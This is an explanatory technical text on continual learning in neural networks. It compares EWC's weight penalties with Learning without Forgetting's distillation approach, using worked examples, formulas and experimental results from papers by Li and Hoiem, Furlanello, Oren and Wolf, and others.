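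Li, Wu and Braverman, in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, study low-rank penalties on two linear regression tasks that have the same true weights but different inputs. They prove that any penalty of rank $k$ leaves substantial error if the first task's inputs are spread evenly over $k + 1$ perpendicular directions that the second task's data seldom cover. A penalty that stores enough vectors to cover every direction in which the old data vary appreciably performs about as well as joint training.

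This limit does not apply to EWC's diagonal, which can have full rank even though it stores only one number per weight. In one setting that Li, Wu and Braverman analyse, each input activates a single weight, so the Hessian is diagonal and a diagonal penalty would be exact.

A diagonal penalty can work even when it approximates the Hessian badly. Heckel considers a linear model that learns two tasks with unlimited data, where each task is to separate two Gaussian clouds of points. If every input feature is equally informative and the two tasks do not conflict, some value of $\lambda$ makes EWC optimal. The importances are then all equal, so a uniform penalty is also optimal. Heckel suggests that permuted MNIST is close to this case, since most pixels are either black or white.

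Heckel's experiment on ten permutations of MNIST supports this. EWC almost matched joint training, and a uniform penalty was only 2% worse than the optimum once he tuned its strength separately for each layer's weights and biases. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a uniform penalty blocked new learning on this test, but they used the same strength everywhere. EWC's success on permuted MNIST is therefore weak evidence that its importances are accurate. Heckel also proves that in other problems of the same type, with three or more dimensions, EWC's error is at least 1.5 times the optimum for every $\lambda$, even with unlimited data.

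*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) analyses two regression tasks with fixed inputs and random noise in the labels. With a strong uniform penalty, the model forgets less but also learns less of the new task. When the tasks are dissimilar, even a well-tuned uniform penalty only partly solves the problem. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers any number of linear tasks and any matrix in the penalty. It derives the best choice of matrices and proves that a uniform penalty is suboptimal.

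The outlook is better when one set of weights fits every task perfectly and the tasks arrive in random order. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) study this case for linear regression in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*. In the worst case, no method's expected loss can fall faster than in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ rounds of learning, and earlier work without a penalty had guaranteed only $1/k^{1/4}$. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, these rates give losses of 0.0001 and 0.1. Levinstein and colleagues prove that regularization, including a uniform penalty, can narrow or close this gap without storing any curvature. Their setting is a linear version of EWC's assumption that a joint solution exists, except that the solution need not lie near the old weights.

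## How does LwF use a network's own old answers?

EWC and its relatives limit how far a network's weights can move, while learning without forgetting (LwF) lets the weights move and limits how far the network's outputs can change. Li and Hoiem reason that if the new network gave exactly the same outputs as the old one on all relevant images, it would be just as accurate on the old task, however much its weights had changed.

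A network with two weights in a row shows how a penalty on output changes differs from EWC. A shared weight $s$ turns an input $x$ into a feature $sx$, and the old task's output weight $o$ turns that feature into the output $osx$. Training on the old task ended at $s = 1$ and $o = 1$. If the new task needs $s = 2$, training can keep every old output the same by lowering $o$ to 0.5. EWC penalises both weight changes, but a penalty on output changes stays at zero.

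LwF doesn't have the old images, so it compares the old and new networks' outputs on the new task's images. Suppose a network can tell dogs, foxes and cats apart, and the new task is to tell wolves from bears. Before training starts, LwF runs every wolf and bear image through the old network and records the probabilities it gives for dog, fox and cat. Although none of these answers can be correct, they show how the old network responds to each image, and LwF trains the new network to keep responding in the same way.

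### Learning from wrong answers

This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, called the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large model, or the average of many models, into one small network. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers contain a lot of information. A network might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The label "BMW" doesn't show these resemblances.

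In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a large network made 67 errors on the MNIST test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

In a variation of this experiment that is closer to what LwF does, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because training had left the bias of the output for 3 much too low. After the researchers raised that bias by 3.5, the value that worked best on the test set, the network recognised 98.6% of the threes, though it had never trained on one. Distilling on 7s and 8s alone gave an error rate of 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% after they lowered the biases for those two digits.

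So a network can learn about absent classes from a teacher's answers on other images. LwF's task is easier than this small network's in one respect, because LwF starts from the old network's weights and only has to preserve what they already do. But 7s and 8s are still handwritten digits, while LwF's new images may look much less like the old ones, which weakens the protection against forgetting.

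### The algorithm

Li and Hoiem divide the weights into three groups. The shared weights $\theta_s$ serve every task. In AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier they used for most of their tests, these are five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The old head $\theta_o$ is the output layer for the old classes, and the new head $\theta_n$ is the output layer for the new ones.

1. Run every new training image through the old network and record its probabilities for the old classes, $y_o$.
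2. Add one output for each new class, connected to the last shared layer, with random starting weights $\theta_n$.
3. Freeze $\theta_s$ and $\theta_o$, and train $\theta_n$ alone until it converges. This is the warm-up.
4. Unfreeze everything and train all the weights together until they converge.

In the last step, the loss for each image is

$$L = \lambda_o \, L_{\text{old}}(y_o, \hat{y}_o) + L_{\text{new}}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + R(\theta_s, \theta_o, \theta_n)$$

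$y_n$ is the correct new label, and $\hat{y}_o$ and $\hat{y}_n$ are the current probabilities from the old and new heads. $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the new task, and $R$ is weight decay, which weakly pulls all the weights towards zero. $\lambda_o$ is the strength of LwF's penalty, with a default of 1. The old head has to train as well, because it may need to adjust to changes in the shared layers, as $o$ did in the two-weight network.

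At test time, someone still has to choose which head to read, so this is the task-incremental setting.

### Softening the answers

$L_{\text{old}}$ compares the recorded and current answers after softening both. For an old class $i$, the softened probabilities are

$$y_o'^{(i)} = \frac{\big(y_o^{(i)}\big)^{1/T}}{\sum_j \big(y_o^{(j)}\big)^{1/T}}, \qquad \hat{y}_o'^{(i)} = \frac{\big(\hat{y}_o^{(i)}\big)^{1/T}}{\sum_j \big(\hat{y}_o^{(j)}\big)^{1/T}}$$

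and the loss is the cross-entropy between them:

$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y_o'^{(i)} \log \hat{y}_o'^{(i)}$$

Li and Hoiem chose the temperature $T = 2$ by trying several values on held-out data. Raising probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax.

Suppose the old network gives a photograph of a wolf the probabilities 0.90 for dog, 0.09 for fox and 0.01 for cat. With $T = 2$, the program takes their square roots, which are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, and divides each by their sum, 1.349, to get about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Fox is now three times as probable as cat, down from nine times.

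Suppose training on wolves and bears has shifted the old head's answer to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which softening turns into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. $L_{\text{old}}$ is then 0.89. Its lowest possible value is 0.77, when the two answers match exactly. This minimum is above zero because the recorded answer is spread over three classes.

The slope of $L_{\text{old}}$ with respect to each old logit is the current softened probability minus the recorded one, divided by $T$. Without softening, the slopes would be −0.30 for dog, 0.21 for fox and 0.09 for cat. With $T = 2$ they are −0.12, 0.06 and 0.06. The probability of cat has grown tenfold and that of fox only about threefold, but without softening, cat, the less probable class, would get less than half as much correction as fox. Softening makes the two corrections about equal.

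Softening also makes all the corrections smaller. Hinton and colleagues found that the corrections shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so they multiplied the distillation loss by $T^2$ to keep its influence about the same when the temperature changes. Li and Hoiem's formula has no such factor, so their $\lambda_o = 1$ at $T = 2$ equals a weight of 0.25 under Hinton's convention.

Current papers use different penalty strengths for LwF, so, as with EWC, a value from one paper can't be carried directly over to another. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) keeps $T = 2$ but includes the $T^2$ factor and sets the weight to 30, which amounts to $\lambda_o = 120$ in Li and Hoiem's formula. Its loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant and so gives the same gradients.

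### What it stores and what it costs

When Li and Hoiem used 5,994 photographs of birds to train a version of AlexNet that already classified 1,000 classes, step 1 produced about six million probabilities, one for each photograph and old class. AlexNet has about 60 million weights. The new head for 200 bird species needs about 819,000 weights, one for each pair of a new class and a unit in the last shared layer. The user can delete the recorded answers and the new images once training ends.

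Unlike EWC, LwF needs nothing from the old task except the trained network, so it also works on a downloaded network whose training data was never released.

Many implementations of LwF now keep a frozen copy of the old network as the teacher instead of recording its answers in advance. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes LwF in this form. The copy takes as much memory as the network itself and adds a forward pass for every image. But it can produce answers for the exact version of an image that the new network is trained on, which is useful because image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and recoloured pictures. Li and Hoiem also used a frozen copy in a video experiment, where the new images arrived during training and the old network's answers couldn't be recorded beforehand.

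The shared layers take most of the computing time. LwF runs each new image through them once and then computes both heads, so it is only slightly slower than fine-tuning. Joint training has to process old images as well. Li and Hoiem's version used the same number of images from each task in every pass through the data, so the work in the shared layers grew in proportion to the number of tasks. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the network for each task also avoids forgetting and trains quickly, but with $m$ tasks it takes $m$ times as long to run on a test image.

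### Adding one task to a large network

Li and Hoiem started from networks already trained on either ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object and over a million training images, or Places2, which has 401 kinds of scene and over eight million. For the new task they used PASCAL VOC (everyday objects, 5,717 images), CUB (200 species of bird), MIT indoor scenes (5,360 images) or MNIST digits, which they included as a case where they expected LwF to struggle.

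The table gives AlexNet's accuracy, in per cent, on the old task and then on the new one. Feature extraction freezes all the old weights, so its old-task accuracy is the same as the original network's.

| Old task → new task | LwF | Fine-tuning | Feature extraction | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → CUB | 55.1 / 57.5 | 50.0 / 56.0 | 57.1 / 52.2 | 55.6 / 56.6 |
| ImageNet → Scenes | 55.9 / 64.5 | 52.5 / 63.5 | 57.1 / 60.8 | 56.4 / 63.9 |
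| Places2 → CUB | 38.4 / 41.7 | 29.3 / 40.9 | 43.1 / 22.3 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Places2 → Scenes | 43.0 / 75.3 | 38.9 / 74.5 | 43.2 / 74.8 | 43.2 / 75.4 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | 52.1 / 99.0 | 47.2 / 99.2 | 57.1 / 98.2 | 56.8 / 99.2 |

LwF kept more of its performance on the old task than fine-tuning did in all five rows. In three of them, it came within about a point of joint training on the old task, even though joint training used the old images. Li and Hoiem found that LwF tended to do slightly better than joint training on the new task and slightly worse on the old one, which they attributed to a different balance between the two losses.

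In the Places2 rows, the benefit of LwF depends heavily on the pair of tasks. Indoor scenes resemble the images the network was already trained on, so freezing all its features works about as well as LwF. Bird images don't resemble them, and frozen features score only 22.3% on the new task. LwF scores 41.7% but loses 4.7 points on Places2.

Li and Hoiem later published an expanded version of the paper, which replaced Places2 with Places365 and averaged results over three runs. When CUB was added to ImageNet on AlexNet, LwF's accuracy was similar to that in the first version, at 54.7% on the old task and 57.7% on the new one. Fine-tuning scored 3.8 and 0.7 points lower, respectively. Adding MNIST lowered old-task accuracy by about 7 points relative to keeping the features fixed, compared with 5 points in the first version.

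LwF compared less well with joint training on VGG, a deeper and more accurate network. When CUB was the new task, joint training beat LwF on ImageNet, the old task, by 2.5 points in the conference paper and 8.0 points in the expanded version. Both versions state that LwF "performs similarly to joint training", but the later VGG figures don't support this for the old task.

The amount of new data also matters, because LwF records the old network's answers only on the new images. Li and Hoiem added VOC as a new task to a network trained on Places2, using 30%, 10% and 3% of the VOC training set. With fewer images, LwF's performance on the old task dropped more than joint training's, but its lead over fine-tuning grew.

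### Doing better on the new task

In the table, LwF beats fine-tuning on the new task in every row except MNIST. This is surprising, because fine-tuning optimises only for the new task while LwF also constrains the network, and Li and Hoiem had not expected it either. They wrote in the conference paper that LwF consistently outperformed fine-tuning on the new task, but changed "consistently" to "often" in the expanded version.

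"Learning without Forgetting" explains the gain as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting the quirks of a small training set. Six thousand bird photographs is a small set for a network with tens of millions of weights. Fine-tuning's low learning rate only indirectly preserves what the network learned from the old task. LwF preserves it more directly, because the shared layers have to keep the features that let the network give the same answers for 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some of those features also help with recognising birds.

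This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. LwF leads in four rows, by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. If these gains came from less overfitting, one would expect them to grow as the new training set shrinks. In the VOC experiment, Li and Hoiem report that LwF's lead over feature extraction on the new task grew with less data, but they don't report the same for its lead over fine-tuning.

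Li and Hoiem also tested LwF on tracking an object through a video. An existing tracker, MD-Net, fine-tunes part of a network on frames of the video it is following, which are very similar, so overfitting is a serious risk. When they replaced the fine-tuning with LwF, using $\lambda_o = 1.6$, the average overlap between the object's predicted and true positions rose from 0.373 to 0.383. Scores varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.70$).

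### The warm-up

Much of fine-tuning's apparent stability in these experiments comes from a warm-up that trains the new head by itself first. In the expanded version of the paper, fine-tuning on CUB left ImageNet accuracy at 50.9% with the warm-up and 42.5% without it. A paper that skipped the warm-up for fine-tuning could therefore report that LwF leads by about 12 points on the old task, instead of the 3.8 that Li and Hoiem report.

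The damage comes from the random weights in a new head. At the start, the head gives each of the 200 species a probability of about 1 in 200, so the loss is about 5.3. The gradient of this large loss reaches the shared layers through the random weights, so it changes the features in directions that depend on the head's starting values, before the head has become useful.

In *Active Long Term Memory Networks*, Furlanello, Zhao and colleagues (2016) isolated this effect in a linear network with one hidden layer. They trained the network on a task, then added a second output layer and trained the network to do the same task through it. The hidden layer was already perfect for the task, so only the second output layer needed to change. Gradient descent changed the hidden layer anyway and damaged the first output, whereas joint training on both outputs did not.

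Later work on adapting pretrained models also found it useful to train the head before training the whole network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared three methods on images from a different distribution than the training images. Average accuracy was 59.3% for plain fine-tuning, 66.2% for training the head alone, and 68.9% for training the head and then the whole network. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) attributes the benefit to smaller changes in the pretrained features. When the head is already accurate, smaller errors are passed back to the earlier layers. The head's weights also grow while it is trained alone, which reduces the changes further.

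LwF itself depends much less on the warm-up, because the distillation loss limits the early damage. In *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, Oren and Wolf (2021) judged the warm-up's effect negligible even in Li and Hoiem's results and left it out. They kept $T = 2$ and $\lambda_o = 1$ but also dropped weight decay, which tended to hurt new tasks in their first experiments.

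### Which parts matter

Li and Hoiem tried several substitutes for the distillation loss. When they added VOC as a new task to a network trained on Places2, softened distillation scored 43.3% on the old task and 72.1 on the new one (VOC scores are mean average precision, not accuracy). Cross-entropy without softening scored 43.6 and 71.8, and the sum of absolute differences between the probabilities scored 43.5 and 71.9. Squared differences were about a point worse on the old task, at 42.2, and scored 72.3 on the new one. The expanded version of the paper compared the losses on more pairs of tasks, and distillation came out slightly ahead. So the choice of loss matters little, as long as some loss keeps the old outputs from changing much.

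Hinton and colleagues partly explain this by showing that, at a high temperature, distillation becomes the same as minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided that each set of logits averages zero. At lower temperatures, distillation gives less weight to very negative logits, which may be mostly noise. At every temperature, the loss is lowest when the old and new outputs match.

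Li and Hoiem also tried fine-tuning with the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_c \|w - w_0\|^2$, which keeps the shared weights $w$ close to their old values $w_0$, and it did clearly worse than LwF. On ImageNet → CUB it scored 4.2 points below LwF on the old task and 2.0 below on the new one. On Places2 → CUB it scored only 0.6 points above plain fine-tuning on the old task and 2.5 below it on the new one. They suggest that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the output. However, this penalty treats all weights equally, and EWC also beat it on scrambled digits, so the result doesn't show that LwF is better than EWC.

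Slowing learning in the shared layers didn't help much either. Li and Hoiem cut the learning rate of the shared weights to a tenth while fine-tuning on VOC. Accuracy on the old task rose from 55.2% to 55.9% for ImageNet and stayed at 41.5% for Places2, while accuracy on VOC was slightly lower in both cases.

Learning without Forgetting also tested adding 1,024 units to each of the network's top three layers. With the old weights frozen, the expanded network kept all of its performance on the old task, but on the new task, CUB, it scored 3.6 points below LwF when the old task was ImageNet and 6.9 points below when it was Places2. Training the expanded network with LwF gave about the same results as LwF alone. Giving each task its own copy of the last one or two hidden layers also gave about the same results, but it needs far more storage because most of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected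 layers.

Li and Hoiem trained with dropout, which Oren and Wolf found can make LwF forget much more. Oren and Wolf split CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes and trained a small AlexNet-like network from scratch. With dropout, the network's final average accuracy was 36.6%, and its accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped by 39.9 points on average. Without dropout, final average accuracy was 56.6% and the average drop was 1.8 points. They argue that dropout makes the teacher stronger but weakens the constraint on the new network, because at each step the distillation loss acts on a random subset of the weights, regardless of which ones the old tasks need.

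Replacing the network with a wide residual network, a more modern design, raised accuracy to 64.2%. Randomly shifting, flipping and recolouring the training images raised it to 80.3%, against 85.3% for joint training with the same changes. Oren and Wolf suggest that altering the images also narrows the gap between the inputs of different tasks, so the old answers are based on images more relevant to the earlier tasks. These results suggest that the original experiments understate what LwF can do, though they come from short sequences of tasks, and longer ones are harder for the method.

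### The same method with the opposite verdict

Furlanello and colleagues developed a nearly identical method in the same year, called Active Long Term Memory (A-LTM). It freezes the network that learned the old task and trains a copy on the new task while matching the frozen network's outputs. It compares the two networks' outputs by squared difference, so there is no temperature to choose. Unlike Li and Hoiem, Furlanello and colleagues concluded that a network needs old inputs to fully retain the old task, unless the old and new images vary in the same ways.

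The old task came from iLab-20M, a collection of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The network trained on about 850,000 images to name 10 categories of vehicle and to tell which of 88 viewpoints a photograph came from (11 cameras at each of 8 turntable angles). The new task was all of ImageNet. In one version of A-LTM, the frozen network produced answers only for ImageNet photographs, and in another it also produced them for replayed iLab-20M images. Accuracy is in per cent.

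| | ImageNet (new) | Viewpoints (old) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 46 | 3 |
| A-LTM, new images only | 40 | 57 |
| A-LTM with replayed old images | 41 | 90 |
| Joint training | 45 | 84 |

Fine-tuning almost entirely erased the old task in Furlanello and colleagues' experiments, but in Li and Hoiem's it lowered performance on the old task by at most about 14 points. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks and partly to their warm-up. They begin with a large, varied dataset and add a small one. Furlanello and colleagues begin with a narrow dataset and add a large one, so the new training is much longer, with ten passes through more than a million images. Li and Hoiem consider their order more practical because people who adapt a network usually start from one already trained well on a lot of data.

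Learning ImageNet first also suits the method better. A network that knows 1,000 kinds of object gives varied answers to photographs of birds, and matching those answers constrains much of what it has learned. If a network first learns to tell apart 88 camera positions, its answers to ImageNet photographs seldom reflect those distinctions, because the photographs typically show an object from a single perspective and include few toy vehicles on turntables.

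The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Without any old images, A-LTM still recovered two thirds of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training on viewpoints, though it lost 6 points on ImageNet. Furlanello and colleagues gave the old task only a tenth of the new task's weight in the loss, because larger values tended to trap the ImageNet training in poor solutions. That low weight cannot explain the 57% reached without replay, since the version with replay used the same weight and reached 90%. The 33-point difference comes from the images on which the frozen network gave its answers.

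## When does each method protect what the other loses?

EWC limits changes to weights and LwF limits changes to outputs, but for small changes the two penalties approximate the same quantity. If the old data were still available, a programmer could protect the old task directly by penalising any change in the network's answers to the old inputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that change. For one input $x$ it is

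$$\text{KL}(x) = \sum_y p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the new probabilities match the old ones, and positive otherwise.

Chaudhry and colleagues expand this quantity for a small change $\delta$ in the weights. The slope term vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gains for some labels cancel the losses for others. The curvature term remains, and its average over the old network's own predictions is the Fisher information:

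$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_A} \text{KL}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i F_i \delta_i^2$$

The second approximation keeps only the diagonal, and the result is EWC's penalty for two tasks with $\lambda = 1$.

In the earlier model with two classes and one weight, the Fisher information is 0.25 when each class has a probability of 0.5. Raising the weight by 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 0.0199, and the formula gives 0.02. Raising it by 4 gives 1.33, and the formula gives 2.

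EWC uses a local approximation to estimate how much the network's outputs on old inputs have changed. LwF compares the old network's actual outputs with the current network's, but on new inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues call the inputs on which a method tries to keep the outputs steady "anchor points". LwF's anchor points are the new task's images, whether or not they resemble the old ones.

### When LwF protects nothing

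A small network shows how much the choice of inputs matters. It has two features, $h_1 = w_1 x_1$ and $h_2 = w_2 x_2$, and two fixed heads. The old head outputs $h_1 + h_2$ and the new head outputs $h_1 - h_2$. Training on the old task used a single input, $(1, 0)$, and ended at $w = (1, 0)$, where the old head outputs 1 for that input. The new task also has a single input, $(1, 1)$, with target −1.

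Before training on the new task, LwF records the old head's output for the new input, which is $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Training then has to keep this sum at 1 while making $w_1 - w_2$ equal to −1. The only solution is $w = (0, 1)$, where the distillation loss is zero but the old head's output for the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.

Fine-tuning ends at the same point. Gradient descent on the new loss lowers $w_1$ at the same rate as it raises $w_2$, so $w_1 + w_2$ never changes and the distillation loss has no effect at any step.

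With squared error, EWC measures each weight's importance as the average of its squared input over the old data, which is 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$. EWC therefore holds $w_1$ at 1 and lets $w_2$ rise to 2, which solves both tasks.

If the old input had been $(1, 1)$, LwF would have been exactly right, and EWC's diagonal penalty would have impeded learning the new task without any benefit, as in the earlier example with the same numbers. The table uses $\lambda = 1$ for EWC.

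| Old input | Method | Final weights | Old output (should be 1) | New output (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Fine-tuning | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | LwF | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | EWC | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | LwF | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | EWC | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 | −1/3 |

EWC's success in the third row also depends on the old task never including inputs like $(1, 1)$. At $w = (1, 2)$, the old head's output for that input has gone from 1 to 3.

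Adding the two penalties together can make both tasks do worse than with EWC alone. With the old input $(1, 0)$ and equal weight on each term, training stops at $(1/3, 1)$, where the old output is 1/3 and the new one is −2/3. LwF's penalty pulls the sum toward 1, which the old task never required and which conflicts with the solution that EWC finds.

### How alike must the inputs be?

Li and Hoiem warned that the new images may be a poor sample of the old task's images, and that substituting them could lower performance. Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017), in *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, split the substitution into two steps. The first replaces the old labels with the old network's outputs, which is reasonable if that network is accurate. The second replaces the old inputs with new ones. They argue that the information lost in this second step depends on how far apart the two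 input distributions are, and that nothing guarantees good results when the distributions are unrelated. Their argument is informal, but the small network above is an example of it.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Furlanello and colleagues' toy-vehicle test, in which the same method kept far more of its performance on the old task when it could also use old images.

A mismatch can also hurt the new task. Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars (2016), in *Expert Gate*, measured how closely related two tasks are without using the old images. For each task, they trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on one kind of image reconstructs other kinds less accurately. If $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the errors of the old and new tasks' autoencoders on the new images, the relatedness is

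$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old autoencoder's error is 10% higher than the new one's, the relatedness is 0.9.

Aljundi and colleagues then compared LwF with ordinary fine-tuning of a network trained on ImageNet. LwF did better on the new task when the tasks were closely related, for example when the network learned human actions after indoor scenes, or letters after house numbers. It did somewhat worse for less related pairs, such as handwritten digits after house numbers. Both of those tasks involve digits, so the look of the images mattered more than the subject. When the new task was recognising car models, LwF failed to reach good accuracy whether the old task was ImageNet or flowers. They suggest that unrelated tasks push the shared weights in different directions.

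### Protecting features

Several methods modify LwF to try to make it less sensitive to the inputs. Rannen Triki and colleagues add a constraint on the features inside the network. After training on the old task, while the old data are still available, they train an autoencoder on the output of the last convolutional layer. It learns to compress these features to 100 numbers (300 for ImageNet) while preserving both the features and the network's accuracy. During training on the new task, the loss includes LwF's distillation term and a penalty on changes to this compressed code, so features that the autoencoder discards can still change.

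An autoencoder takes up 3 megabytes, compared with 250 for the network. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy AlexNet loses on the old task after training on one new task.

| Old task → new task | Fine-tuning | LwF | LwF with protected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Scenes | 9.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet → Birds | 15.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet → Flowers | 6.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
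| Flowers → Scenes | 24.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Flowers → Birds | 19.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

LwF lost more accuracy on the old task when that task was flowers, a narrow dataset of about 2,000 images, than when it was ImageNet. It also fell further behind fine-tuning on the new task. With birds as the new task, the gap was 5.3 points after flowers and 0.1 after ImageNet. LwF still prevented most of the forgetting in every comparison.

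Protecting features saved about another point each time. The gain is probably small because the penalty still measures the features on new images, so the mismatch remains. Protecting features also gives up one of LwF's advantages, because training the autoencoder requires the old data. Oren and Wolf describe other researchers' gains from the method as marginal, and they got poor results when they tried it with residual networks.

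### Adapting the teacher

Another repair concerns batch normalisation, which many image networks use to keep their internal values in a steady range. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean from each unit's values and divides by their standard deviation. During training, it computes these statistics from the current batch and also keeps a running average of them for use after training.

LwF's teacher is frozen, so its running averages still describe the old images, while the new network's statistics follow the new images. The two networks can therefore give different outputs for the same photograph even if their weights are identical. The distillation loss penalizes this difference as if it were forgetting, and training changes the weights to compensate, which needlessly overwrites knowledge.

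*Adapt Your Teacher* (Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues, 2023) lets the teacher update its statistics on the new images while its weights stay frozen. The tests use the harder class-incremental setting, which lowers all the scores. The figures are accuracies in per cent, measured after each task and averaged. The first pair of columns uses LwF's own loss, which treats each old task separately, and the second uses a single softmax over all the old classes.

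| Test | Separate tasks: frozen | Separate tasks: adapted | Single softmax: frozen | Single softmax: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 43.74 | 46.21 | 42.52 | 45.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 34.58 | 36.26 | 31.89 | 37.11 |
| Six specialised datasets, 24 tasks | 32.17 | 43.95 | 30.14 | 42.86 |

The largest gains came from the last test, in which the network moved between photographs of actions, aircraft, cars, birds, rooms and flowers. In another experiment, Szatkowski and colleagues added noise to the images of every other CIFAR-100 task, and the adapted teacher's advantage grew with the noise. These results support the idea that a change in inputs harms LwF partly through the teacher's statistics.

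They also checked that the batch normalisation statistics were responsible. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, final accuracy was 27.5% with the frozen teacher and 32.2% with the adapted one. Training the teacher's weights on the new data as well gave about 31.4%, but the gain over the frozen teacher almost disappeared if the teacher's statistics stayed fixed. Replacing batch normalisation with methods that don't keep running averages lowered accuracy to about 22%.

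Adapting the teacher doesn't supply the missing old inputs, though. In a network trained from scratch on DomainNet, where consecutive tasks come from different visual domains, it raised LwF's score over 12 tasks only from 16.31% to 16.74%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with half of the classes in the first task and the rest in ten small tasks, the adapted teacher even scored slightly worse than the frozen one, probably because the statistics from such a large first task already described the whole dataset well.

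### Distilling on outside images

If the new task's images don't preserve the network's earlier learning well, a programmer can look for images that do so better. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) use a large stream of unlabelled images, such as those on the web, in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*.

Most images in such a stream have nothing to do with the old task, so the method runs up to a million of them through the old network and keeps those the network classifies most confidently, balanced across the old classes. These make up 30% of the outside set, and the other 70% are random. Networks are often confident about things they have never learned, so training also uses random images to teach the network to spread its probabilities evenly across classes when an image is unfamiliar. That makes its confidence a better guide for choosing images when the next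 task arrives. After training, the user deletes the outside images.

On ImageNet, the method had 15.8% higher accuracy and 46.5% less forgetting than the best earlier method. Without the outside images, the gains were only 4.8% and 6.0%, so most of the improvement came from the images. But the method also replayed a small stored set of old examples and used two additional teachers, so the result doesn't show how much outside images would help plain LwF.

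A more direct fix is to store a few old inputs and keep the network's outputs on them stable. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), a survey, reports that Benjamin and colleagues found this effective in 2019 even with a small sample. However, *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) says that earlier methods of this kind did not consistently beat weight penalties, and it proposes a way to choose which inputs to remember. Storing old inputs also gives up the main attraction of EWC and LwF, which is that they don't need to keep old data.

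### Oren and Wolf's defence of LwF

By 2021, many papers had used LwF as a weak baseline. Oren and Wolf argued that researchers had underrated it by testing it on old networks, often with dropout. They split CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into 40 tasks of five classes. They always gave the network the identity of the task.

The table gives the final average accuracy, in per cent, with randomly altered training images. HAT gives each task its own mask over the network's units, and hypernetworks generate separate weights for each task.

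| Method | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 62.9 | 68.4 | 75.2 | 63.8 |
| HAT | 70.5 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 67.3 |
| Hypernetworks | 69.5 | 78.2 | 85.3 | 60.7 |
| LwF | 80.3 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 78.6 |
| Joint training | 85.3 | 89.9 | 93.2 | 86.7 |

LwF beat every other method that didn't use old data, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points on average from each task's original accuracy. Scores on CIFAR-100 rise with the number of tasks because each task then has fewer classes to choose from.

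The scores for LwF and EWC are not directly comparable, because the two methods used different networks. LwF used a wide residual network, but EWC did poorly on it, so Oren and Wolf report EWC's results on a small AlexNet-like network. Without altered images, LwF scored 56.6% on five tasks on the AlexNet-like network after they removed dropout, and EWC scored 58.6% with dropout. On 40 Tiny-ImageNet tasks, LwF scored 66.9% and EWC scored 63.3%. The two methods were therefore close on similar networks, and LwF leads in the table mostly because it can benefit from a better network.

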